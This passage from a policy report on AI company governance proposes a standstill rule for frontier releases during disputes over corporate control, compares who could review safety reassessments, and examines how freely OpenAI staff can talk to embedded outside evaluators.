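One entry in the register can already change from unknown to true. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, confirms that Paul Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation a second director, out of eleven, who is not on the company's board.

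A good list of requests achieves little if the sender can't withhold anything from the company. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August 2026 to ask for logs of its security incidents. OpenAI replied three weeks later, and Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs. The same request would carry more weight from a committee that was deciding whether to approve a release.

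### A standstill while control is in dispute

OpenAI's 2023 crisis lasted five days. A two-week impact analysis would have finished after the dispute ended, and the people who should have ordered it were fighting each other. For an event like that, a developer needs a rule adopted in advance that takes effect without a new decision.

The rule could be a standstill, which would immediately impose the limits of a full reopening (no new frontier models, wider access or looser safeguards). It would also freeze the safety framework. Otherwise, whoever wins the dispute could rewrite the release rules before anyone checked whether the next model met them. The standstill should also cover high-risk internal tests, because the Hugging Face attack began in internal testing. Existing products would stay online unless staff withdrew them, and the exemption for security fixes and better filters would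 still apply.

It is unconfirmed whether any leading developer has such a rule. The nearest public example followed an incident, not a corporate change. After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to it until the company showed that it could run them in a controlled way. They also asked it to preserve its records and protect employees who report wrongdoing. These requests were not an order, but a standstill could include all three. Records are easy to lose in a takeover, and a developer would find it harder to wait out a freeze that lasts until someone supplies proof than one that ends on a set date.

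The board should not be the only body that can declare a standstill, since it may be split or newly replaced. Tying the declaration to facts that anyone can check is safer, such as the chief executive leaving with no agreed successor, two groups both claiming to be the board, or most of the directors changing in a week. The chair of the safety committee, the head of safety and an outside evaluator could each be allowed to confirm alone that one of these events has happened. The engineers who run releases should know the rule by heart, because they would receive the contradictory orders.

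The standstill can end once nobody disputes who is in charge, those with stopping powers have confirmed in writing what they can stop and which releases are pending, and the impact analysis is complete. At OpenAI, the standstill would have begun on Friday 17 November 2023 and could have ended a week or two after the settlement the following Tuesday. A standstill needs an outer limit of perhaps 30 days. If the dispute continues past that limit, releases could resume one at a time, each with the consent of both sides or of a reviewer they had agreed on.

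The exemption for security fixes is hard to apply, because the best remedy for a model that users keep tricking may be a newer model. Waiting for permission to release it leaves the public exposed, but if staff can decide for themselves, they could label almost any release a fix. One compromise is to allow a replacement if tests show that it is no more capable in the dangerous areas than the model it replaces. Freezing the safety framework can also delay needed protections, as a badly timed freeze would have done in 2026, when OpenAI's framework needed new safeguards. The developer could allow additions during a standstill as long as the old text also stays in force.

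A standstill also gives leverage to whichever side would lose less by waiting. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a week. Directors who wanted the chief executive gone could start the dispute just before the launch, and every week of delay would push management towards a settlement. An investor with a larger stake in a rival company might welcome the delay however the dispute ended. The rule could also protect a reckless chief executive, because cautious directors would know that a dismissal would freeze the business and that employees with shares would blame them for it.

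The drawbacks of a freeze grow with its length. Leading developers release models every few months, so a freeze of a week or two will often delay nothing. A freeze is worth having during short disputes, when nobody has time to think, but it is much harder to defend during a court battle that lasts half a year.

### Who should judge the result

A developer's board or safety committee would normally check a reassessment. If that body has changed, its new members would be judging their own fitness. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that OpenAI had the SSC oversee its review of the Hugging Face attack. This created a similar problem, because one open question was what the SSC itself had known beforehand. There are three main alternatives to the board.

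| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | Poor if the event changed its members or who elects them | Everything in principle, but it depends on what managers pass on | Can stop a release and dismiss managers |
| An outside evaluator | Better, although the developer usually chooses it and sets its terms | Whatever the developer agrees to | Can publish, within the terms of its agreement |
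| A state attorney general | Independent of the company, but usually an elected politician | Can demand documents, and has regular meetings with OpenAI | Can go to court, which is slow |
| A regulator with licensing powers | Good, if it does not depend on the industry for money or staff | Can inspect at any time the law allows | Could refuse consent, but no US regulator licenses advanced AI |

Outside evaluators work on very different terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations whose staff will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and has secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

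*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit research lab Transluce studies OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined. The full report goes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can also hear disputes.

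These terms are reasonable for studying a model when management is the likely obstacle. They would not suit a study of the SSC itself, because the committee would receive complaints about its own conduct. After a change to the SSC, the disputes and the unredacted report should go to someone else, most obviously the Attorney General of California.

A developer that can review a report before publication can also have evidence removed without changing the conclusions. METR (2025) disclosed one such edit to its assessment of how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss models. In discussing how OpenAI followed up a recommendation, METR had compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to delete the comparison because it regards drafts as confidential. A reassessment depends heavily on comparing old texts with new ones, so its terms should protect the reviewer's right to publish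 those comparisons.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a committee can't stop a release, because the company could release the model in the meantime.

An evaluator already working inside the developer could start the reassessment on the day control changed, while a newcomer might spend the whole dispute negotiating access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating problems. The embedded evaluator's contract should run for a fixed term that a new owner cannot cut short.

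Regulators could fill the gap left by voluntary access, but mostly don't yet. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The agency does not approve releases, however. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal called for mandatory independent audits under his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI has also asked California to add independent audits to SB 53.

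Until such a law exists, it is probably best to divide the job. An outside evaluator, chosen before the event, establishes the facts and sends the same unredacted report to the board and the attorney general. The board still decides whether to release the model, and publishes its reasons if it rejects a finding. OpenAI is well placed to do this because the Attorney General of California can already hire experts at the Foundation's expense. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves outside reviewers of risk reports, so if the Trust changed, the evaluator should be a reviewer whom the previous trustees had approved.

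### How freely staff can inform an outside evaluator

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to point out what the documents omit. The best recent evidence on whether they can do so safely is OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme.

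OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and did not lose their jobs for speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations, but it did not disclose them or link them to METR. The company also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

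The researchers give a quite different account. Korbak says OpenAI gave one reason, the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and did so only verbally and without examples. Balesni reports being told in the exit call that the problem was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

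The reason OpenAI gave Wang for the dismissal was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, after opening a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. Neither account has much to do with evaluators, so the evidence about talking to outsiders comes from the other two dismissals.

METR declined to comment to NPR, and neither side has published documents that would settle the matter. OpenAI may well be right, and a company that could not dismiss people for mishandling secrets would be reluctant to give any evaluator access. But colleagues who saw the dismissals had no public account of what the three did wrong, and Balesni and Korbak both say they were told the dismissals concerned their contact with outsiders. Whatever the true reason, this is enough to make a careful employee say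 less.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit outside access. OpenAI has not ended that work, since METR is one of the four embedded organisations, but the fear about access has more support. Altman promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access", and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion.

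According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

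The new rules tell staff more clearly what is allowed, as the dismissed researchers had asked. They also bar employees who are not on the list from raising worries privately with Apollo Research, so a safety argument should not assume that staff would tell evaluators about a problem. In a reassessment, the reviewer should choose whom to interview, and the company should promise each interviewee in writing not to punish them for that conversation. The reviewer should also publish how many of the requested interviews took place.

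### Signs that a reassessment has failed

A review that covered only the documents, and not how they worked in practice, is easy to recognise because it quotes clauses but contains no times, dates of incidents or accounts of anyone using a power. Such a review of Anthropic would have correctly found that its Trust could elect a majority of the board, but would have missed the seat that stayed empty for months.

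A reviewer's sources show when a finding relies on a secret contract. For example, a reviewer who says that the SSC has an approval right, but can't say whether silence counts as approval, has probably read the memorandum with California and not the contract behind it. The finding may be correct, but the report should present it as a statement by OpenAI, and the safety argument should leave out any claim that needs more support than that statement.

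Comparing a review's start date with when the company signed the deal or committed to the launch shows whether the review began too late. Reviewers who start after the company has promised customers a model will rarely conclude that those customers can't have it. The same suspicion is fair if reviewers finish the day before a launch and ask for no changes. Publishing the scope note when the work begins, rather than with the results, makes the dates hard to disguise.

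A developer can also carry out a good review but leave the old text in force, so that staff have a safety framework as outdated as OpenAI's. Searching the framework for the names of the company, its boards and its committees will catch most of these errors. If every claim in the safety argument keeps its old wording after a major event, the reviewer should ask to see the evidence for the three claims the event is most likely to affect.
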